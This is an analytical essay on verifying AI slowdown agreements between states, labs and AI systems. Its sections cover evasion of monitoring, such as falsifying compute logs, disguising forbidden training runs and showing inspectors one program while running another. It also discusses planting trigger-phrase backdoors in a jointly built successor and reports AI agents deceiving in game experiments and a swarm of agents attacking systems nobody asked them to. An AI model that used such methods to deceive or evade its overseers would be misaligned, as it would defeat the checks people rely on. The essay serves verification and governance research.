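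A small error in counting chips could hide an entire violation, whereas a 1 percent error in counting a large nuclear arsenal would hardly affect the balance of power. Suppose a country has five million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors lose track of 1 percent. The missing 50,000 could carry out a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours, or one of 10²⁶ in about 58 days. An annual count would be too slow to prevent either run.

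Electricity use is another clue. If each chip and its cooling needed 1.4 kilowatts, 50,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts, and an intelligence agency might well notice a new site of that size. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 megawatts apiece and would be easier to mistake for ordinary industry. To use them as one machine, the host would need the same advances in distributed training that could undermine the limits on network links.

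Chips made before the treaty are the hardest to account for. Inspectors can watch a factory's output from the first day of a treaty, but for older chips they would depend on sales records and the owner's declaration. This gap would shrink as old chips wore out or became obsolete. Governments could start to close it now by keeping better records of who buys chips.

### A declared data centre that lies

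A host might instead admit inspectors and falsify its log. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 chips of the same speed, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours a month. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, so the host would have to hide just under 10 percent of a month's work.

Random checks work well against a simple lie. If the log has 1,000 equal entries a month and about 96 of them are false, a random sample of 30 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. If the host spreads the forbidden run over a year, false entries make up only 0.8 percent of the log, but the inspectors check 360 entries in that time and are about as likely to draw a false one.

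These figures assume that inspectors recognize every false entry they re-run. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching the host falls to 77 percent. A disguise that always worked would reduce it to zero, however many entries the inspectors checked. For example, a host might split one forbidden run into parts and present them as small permitted runs. Baker and colleagues list tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

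A subtler way to cheat is to exaggerate how long a permitted job took. The host could claim that a job took 110 hours when efficient code would have taken 100, and use the spare time for something else. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast the job should have run. If their estimates could be wrong by 10 percent, the host could hide 720,000 chip-hours a month, slightly more than the forbidden run needs.

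Cheating is still much harder in a declared data centre than in a secret one, because the host has to evade sensors, sampling and staff at the same time. The margin for error matters less under a higher limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 10,000 chips for more than nine months, which no host could explain as inefficiency.

### Limits that better algorithms outrun

Even perfect monitoring of chips would not stop engineers from learning to do more with each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a fixed limit on computation would allow six times as much effective training after one year and 36 times after two. After about two years and seven months, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match what a run of 10²⁶ achieves today.

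Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that banned only training runs above that level would have permitted most of those models.

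Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. If analysts in an open society misjudge a company that sells its models to the public, foreign intelligence agencies may do worse with a secret state project.

One remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. At the speeds assumed above, the number of chips needed to reach the limit in a month would fall from about 960 to 27 over those two years. Inspectors would soon have to watch clusters that fit in an ordinary office, and the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how fast algorithms were improving.

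Limiting compute might slow this progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If a treaty cut the annual gain from sixfold to about 2.4-fold, a hundredfold improvement would take a little over five years instead of two years and seven months. The sixfold estimate comes from a period without such limits, so we can't use it to predict how large this effect would be.

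The draft treaty's ban on research addresses the problem directly but would be the hardest part to verify. A new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads until someone uses it, so inspectors would depend almost entirely on interviews, informants and spies. I doubt either government would rely on those alone for its security.

### Chip controls instead of an agreement

The United States already limits Chinese AI without China's consent by controlling exports of advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart concede that a verified agreement may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and well-protected models preserve the American lead. The United States could then govern the most advanced AI through its own laws.

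Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. According to Reuters, he added that China had ordered few while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. A new US rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new chip curbs among the strains on the détente.

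The great advantage of controls is that Washington doesn't have to trust Beijing. But they restrain only one side, so they do nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory. They may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States is heading for a breakout. Powell's model shows why a side that expects to fall behind may act early.

Scher and Thiergart point out that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which leaves fewer governments to bring into a later treaty. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own factories, and inspectors would then have to monitor a second supply chain that Beijing controls.

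The two approaches could also work together. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use its chips, it could relax bans that now cover whole countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. The United States might sell China better chips fitted with monitoring devices and stop deliveries after a violation. Stopping deliveries would be a milder penalty than ending the whole agreement, but it would become ineffective once Chinese chips were as good.

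### Talk first or build first?

One argument for talks without binding limits is that the two governments are more likely to accept them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods cost little, expose few secrets and could stop a misunderstanding from turning into a crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

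It is also unclear which limits would make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a cap on training operations, may fail to address the danger that prompted it. A government could give up advantages without becoming safer if it accepted a poorly chosen cap, and it would reward a cheating rival if the cap it accepted could not be verified.

Talks alone leave each side's incentives mostly unchanged, however, and give neither any evidence that the other is holding back.

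Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. A serious AI accident might do the same. But those who want to build verification now argue that if the instruments take three years to develop and the political will lasts for one, governments that wait for an accident won't have the instruments in time.

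Sceptics can answer that instruments designed today may not suit the AI of three years from now, especially if training moves to many small clusters. But tamper-proof enclosures, records of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers would keep their value whatever happens to training methods, and would also be useful for domestic regulation. Monitoring could also leak secrets or give a government new power over its own companies. Baker and colleagues take these risks seriously and would limit monitoring to large-scale computing.

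The United States and China could test the equipment before either accepts a limit. The United States and the Soviet Union held their Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, two years before they ratified the treaty it was meant to support. The United States and China could each set aside a small cluster, train an unimportant model on it and let the other side try to verify the log with its own instruments. Each could also plant a few false entries to see whether the inspectors found them. The trial would reveal little about either country's best models, but it would replace some of the guesses about error rates with measurements.

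## Could rival AI companies hold each other to a slowdown?

American AI companies, unlike the United States and China, are subject to a common government. Congress could limit how fast they develop AI, send inspectors into their data centres and fine any company that broke the rules. It has not done so. Competition law may also forbid the companies from agreeing on limits themselves, so a court is currently more likely to punish them for making such an agreement than to enforce it.

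### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but some kinds are illegal whatever their purpose. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that agreements to limit output are a leading example. A court could see a joint pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

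Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves to the scheme.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
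| Each company has its own contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test also stops its rivals |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High, because a court might refuse to consider their reasons |
| A statute requires the companies to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Safety might not be a defence even if a court did consider the reasons. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

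Features such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement. In the running example, suppose each company that keeps the deal faces expected legal costs of 1 per round, which reduces the value of cooperation from 3 to 2. Under permanent retaliation, the lowest discount factor δ that can sustain the deal then rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If expected legal costs are 2 per round, keeping the deal is worth no more than having no deal.

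The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. They could say when they would tolerate a safety pause, but that would help only partly, because state attorneys general can sue regardless.

### Testing each other's models

Companies can also cooperate without limiting output, for example by testing safety jointly. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists this as one of several useful kinds of cooperation that companies may avoid for fear of competition law.

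In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

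The two companies gave each other access but made no promises about the future. If one had refused access, the other would have known at once and could have refused in return, much as the United States and Russia did with inspections. But the tests covered only models that were already public, so they could not show what either company was training next or how fast.

### Offers made in public

In an essay published by June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The offer did not require Anthropic to do anything at the time, because nobody could verify a pause. The condition was also hard to meet, because several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. If five companies each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying for a year, the chance that all five would comply would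 be 59 percent.

Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, this would only change which company was in the lead. The response to a 2023 open letter gives some support to this worry. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, used the letter to ask every company to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

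In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. More than 1,200 had signed within a day or so (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement contained no commitments that a company could break. John Schulman, a signatory, said its value was in creating "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. That could matter a good deal if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

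Amodei went further on 12 September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
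3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. Matching a rival's small step is a sensible way to begin, and evaluators would notice immediately if a company locked them out. The second step was still a proposal, and Amodei wrote that some of the talks it required would need a narrow exemption from competition law.

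Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. His policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan recounts in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down.

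The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and on press reports, and have no leaked documents. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) and do not object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the case puts the companies in an awkward position, because a public, specific offer is easier for a rival to rely on but also easier for a plaintiff to use as evidence.

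### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

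The accord is a weak basis for a slowdown because it sets no limit on the pace of development. Each company's auditors report to its own board, so rivals might never hear about a failure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, the president's displeasure and perhaps stricter rules later, since the text leaves room for future laws.

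Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The board could become a real verifier only if it had access to the companies and the power to act on what it found.

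### A delay of six weeks

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law and the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. The company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

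Unlike the earlier offers, the delay did not depend on what rivals did, and it required some sacrifice from Anthropic, though how much is uncertain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. If they are right, even a company that cared mainly about winning could accept such a delay, so rivals should not treat it as strong evidence of Anthropic's intentions. The pause in releases may be the bigger sacrifice because it affects revenue.

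An agreement not to release new models is easier to check than an agreement not to train them, because outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model but not when it starts a training run. Suppose companies agreed not to train larger models, and a violation came to light only when the new model was released six months later. For the deal to hold, each company would have to value next month's payoff at least 0.89 times as much as this month's (a monthly δ of 0.89). If an evaluator reported the violation within a month, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

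Anthropic was not obliged to anyone to maintain this delay, so ending it early would have damaged only its credibility. Critics already doubt how long its commitments last. In November, The Next Web reported on a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

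Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the closest thing the companies have to a neutral verifier. Amodei wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. However, bank supervisors work for a public authority and have a legal right to be there, while an AI company invites its evaluators and can ask them to leave.

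An AI company may also choose its own evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for federal law, would have developers themselves engage an independent evaluator. If they also paid the evaluator, it might lose the next contract for reporting problems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, names as a possible evaluator, avoided part of this problem. As of 2025 it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepted free access to their models and still depended on their permission.

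METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of what such an evaluator can establish. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

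METR had also seen examples left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival reading only the published documents would therefore have been too optimistic. METR could say so publicly, which is a point in favour of the arrangement, although readers could not judge the examples for themselves.

Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than checking whether a company has kept to a slowdown. An evaluator with an employee's access to computing records could probably tell whether a large training run had begun. It would have more trouble checking a limit on the pace of research, since a company could make progress through many small experiments and better algorithms.

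How much evaluators learn also depends on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

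Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator with unlimited access could pass them to a competitor. But the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An evaluator will learn less from employees who are unsure what they may say, even if the company never intended to silence anyone.

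An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. In the earlier inspection example, the chance of being caught had to exceed 25 percent to deter a violation. Suppose an evaluator notices 60 percent of violations, but the company's confidentiality rules keep two-thirds of those from its rivals. The rivals then learn of only 20 percent, which is too few to deter cheating. One remedy is a contract that lets the evaluator announce, without asking permission, only whether the company has complied. The companies could agree on the wording in advance, though their lawyers might worry that using the same wording would look like evidence of an agreement between competitors.

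### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown could preserve the leader's advantage. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

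A slowdown can be good for everyone even if it also serves the leading company that proposes it. But a lopsided deal is harder to sustain because the side that gains less needs more patience to keep to it, and a company in third or fourth place may think it gains very little from a slowdown.

Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because job applicants and customers reward them. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but argues that Anthropic's success also draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate anyway. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

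AI company leaders agree more about legislation. By July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace the development of frontier AI and set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over the design of its successors. Congress could give the evaluators a legal right of entry and protect employees who speak to them. A company that slowed down because the law required it would also face little legal risk under the Sherman Act.

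Trump prefers the companies to police themselves, so a law like this may not pass soon. It would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless Beijing accepted similar limits.

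## Could two AI systems bind themselves to each other?

Anthropic offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but the rivals had to guess whether the company would keep its promise. A computer program can contain such a conditional promise as an instruction, which another program can read before it acts. In theory, two programs can therefore cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where two governments would both defect.

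### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing a move, and neither player could do better by submitting a different program. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) constructed one for the prisoner's dilemma in which both players submit the same one-instruction program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

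If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each side gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. The punishment comes in the same round as the violation, so the detection lag is zero and it doesn't matter how patient the players are. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for one-round games. Programs of this kind can stabilize any combination of strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Since more than one deal can be stable, the players still have to agree on which one to write into their programs.

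Programs are only one kind of conditional commitment. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price removes the competitor's reason to cut prices, and a contract binds each signatory because the other has signed too. Such promises can contradict each other. If A promises to copy B's move and B promises to do the opposite of A's, no pair of moves keeps both promises. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows how to avoid this problem and proves that simple commitment devices can support the same wide range of outcomes in any two-player game.

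The matching program is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if someone adds a comment to one copy, the other copy will defect, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. Each side then gets 1 instead of 3. Two rivals could agree on the exact text in advance, so this is less of an obstacle for them than for a large group of strangers. But neither could later fix an error unless the other made the same change at the same time.

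### Cooperating by proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. It could run the other program to find out, but if each program runs the other, neither finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids this problem by looking for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

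When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof about the other, so it isn't obvious that either will find one. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 answers this question. Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself.

The two FairBots use the theorem as follows:

1. The second FairBot's code shows that it will cooperate if there is a proof that the first one cooperates.
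2. The first FairBot's code shows the same about the second.
3. A proof that both cooperate would include a proof that each one does, so by steps 1 and 2 both would cooperate.
4. The system can therefore show that a proof of mutual cooperation would make mutual cooperation true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove mutual cooperation. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. Suppose each program had a more generous default and cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect. The same five steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", would then prove that both defect.

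FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic never proves anything false. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. With the running payoffs, the three programs would earn the following:

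| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Real computers can't keep searching for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length, and these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But the search could be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10³³ strings of just 20 symbols. The two sides could avoid most of this work by giving each other a finished proof, because checking a proof is much faster than finding one.

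### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to simulate the opponent's program without getting caught in an infinite loop. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against his program and copies the opponent's move. If two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations averaging about 20 programs. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that move.

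An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 5 in 5 percent of cases and 1 in the rest, averaging 1.2, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. The method needs no proofs and, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, treats two programs alike if they act the same way. But each side has to give the other a working copy of its program, which would be a serious loss if the program were a company's best AI model.

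*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends these methods to players with secrets, using programs that decide what to reveal as well as what to do. This could help two governments that are unsure of each other's arsenals, as long as the figures they disclose are true.

### Is the program on display the one in control?

Barasz and colleagues warn that their theorems do not prove that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, and they call perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the set-up. Each side must show the code it will actually run, the other side must be able to understand that code, and its owner must not replace it later. All three conditions are difficult to meet with today's AI models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training.

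In Tennenholtz's model, both programs run on one shared computer, which he says one could view as a mediator. Two rivals have no such computer, so A could show B the code for FairBot while using a different program to make its decisions. A cryptographic hash could prove that A had not altered the file, but not that A's chips were running it.

Suppose B can inspect A's hardware and has probability h of catching a switch before the round begins. If B catches it, both sides defect and A gets 1. Otherwise A gets 5, so A expects 5 − 4h from switching and 3 from honesty. The inspection deters A if h is at least 50 percent. If an unnoticed switch gave A lasting dominance worth 21, h would have to be at least 90 percent. The inspection would need equipment inside A's building that both sides trusted, so the rivals would face the same authentication problem as with warhead detectors.

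Even if A runs the right program, something has to carry out the program's decision. A program that outputs "pause" stops a data centre only if it controls the chips or the power supply and A can't bypass that control.

Understanding a learned model is harder still. No general method can read an arbitrary program's code and predict what it will do. FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof that the other program will cooperate, so it would almost always defect against a large learned model. The model's own developer may know little more than a rival does. The scenario *AI 2027* explains that a company can write down the principles it wants an AI to follow and train it on them, but can't check whether the AI has adopted them. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory and input text, so a rival would need to see those as well.

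Developers also replace their models often. Program equilibrium covers one decision, and an owner can retrain the model or turn it off afterward. If B notices the replacement only three rounds later, the two sides are back in the ordinary repeated game, where permanent retaliation works only if δ is at least about 0.79. B would learn nothing about a second system that A never declared.

An AI system could avoid some of these difficulties by writing a short program to make one decision. The other system would then need to understand a page of code instead of billions of parameters. Both sides would still need trusted hardware to ensure that only this program controlled the outcome.

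### Language models that read each other's programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code for 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

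An accuracy of 84 percent would be enough for the running example. Suppose each side cooperates only if it judges the other's program to be honest, and misjudges honest and dishonest programs equally often. If the two sides' errors are independent, an honest program averages 2.81 and one that always defects averages 1.64. But a hostile programmer could do much more than change names, such as hide a rare condition under which the program defects. The models were also less accurate on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, though they might also be better at hiding such tricks.

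In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds. Before writing a new program, the model could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could read each other while playing. The researchers told some players simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. They ran every pairing ten times, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about collecting coins on a grid.

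The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than those opponents. The cooperative players lost a moderate amount to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, only payoff maximizers remained. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

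The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ended up as simple variants of tit-for-tat. The experiment therefore supports ordinary reciprocity better than it supports program equilibrium, which matters most when there is only one round and no history. Tit-for-tat was probably also in the models' training data. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

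### Nuclear crises without binding promises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested language models that could make promises but had no way to bind themselves to keep them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

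In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that this was an accident.

The models sometimes announced actions they did not intend to take. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under severe pressure, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

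Deadlines changed who won. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent with one. Each model played only a handful of games under each condition. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. The effect of deadlines resembles the problem of a known last round.

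Payne's results show that capable models do not reliably reach a settlement, but they are little evidence of what the same models would do if they could bind themselves to an agreement. The models were also playing rival leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, which may have encouraged aggression. Every game had a winner, including the three between copies of the same model. In those three games, being copies was not enough to make the models cooperate, although some philosophers have argued that two identical reasoners should cooperate because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion.

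In an earlier tournament that Payne describes, models made almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did very badly among hostile opponents. Two governments that delegated a negotiation to AI could therefore get different results depending on which models they used.

### Building a successor together

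Two AI systems could jointly build a third instead of proving things about themselves. The computer engineer Wei Dai compared this to a merger of two companies. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that the new AI would pursue a weighted average of the two systems' goals and take over everything they owned. He thought checking a new AI during construction would be much easier than checking what code an existing one was running.

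The two systems could proceed in five steps:

1. They agree on the successor's goals and on how much weight each side's goals will have.
2. They agree on its design, code and training data.
3. They build it at a site that both monitor, and each checks every step.
4. They transfer their resources to it.
5. They shut down.

Dai argues convincingly that if both systems watch their successor being built from the beginning, neither can secretly substitute a different program. But watching doesn't ensure that they understand the result. If the successor is a learned model, each side can confirm that it was trained on the agreed data with the agreed code, perhaps by repeating random parts of the training on its own chips. A could still have hidden examples in the data that teach the successor to favour A when it sees a certain phrase, and B might follow the whole process without noticing.

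*AI 2027* accepts that this kind of construction is impossible today. It expects it to become easy once researchers can reliably give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend, because they could then give it a treaty to follow. But in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario in the same setting, even AIs that far surpass human researchers are not entirely sure they have built their deal into the successor's goals.

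Maximizing a weighted average can also make a merger unacceptable to one side. Suppose each side cares only about its own use of a shared resource, and every unit is equally valuable in either use. With weights of 51 and 49 percent, the successor would devote the whole resource to the first side's use, so the second side would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that split the resource equally, but that successor would not be maximizing a weighted average. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found more generally that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into one that is irrational by the standards of decision theory.

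Transferring resources to the successor is another fair exchange problem. One solution is to program the successor to act for A alone if B fails to transfer its resources, and for B alone if A fails, so that neither side loses by going first. The successor then serves as the trusted third party that a fair exchange needs, but only if both sides already trust it.

### Replacing the chips in stages

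In *AI 2027*, the United States and China gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only the successor, called Consensus-1. Suppose the two countries start with equal computing power and each has replaced 30 percent of its chips. A country that breaks the deal can use only its remaining 70 percent. The 30 percent it replaced now enforce the treaty, so together with all of its rival's chips they outmatch it by 130 to 70. The ratio would be only 110 to 90 if each country had replaced 10 percent of its chips, and 150 to 50 if each had replaced half.

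The deterrent against cheating is weakest at the beginning and grows with every step, whereas in an ordinary deal carried out in small steps it is weakest at the end, when the parties have little left to lose. The replaced chips could also be used to look for hidden data centres, and finding these is a weak point of every other method of verifying limits on AI. But the arrangement assumes that chips translate directly into power and that nobody can make the new chips run anything else.

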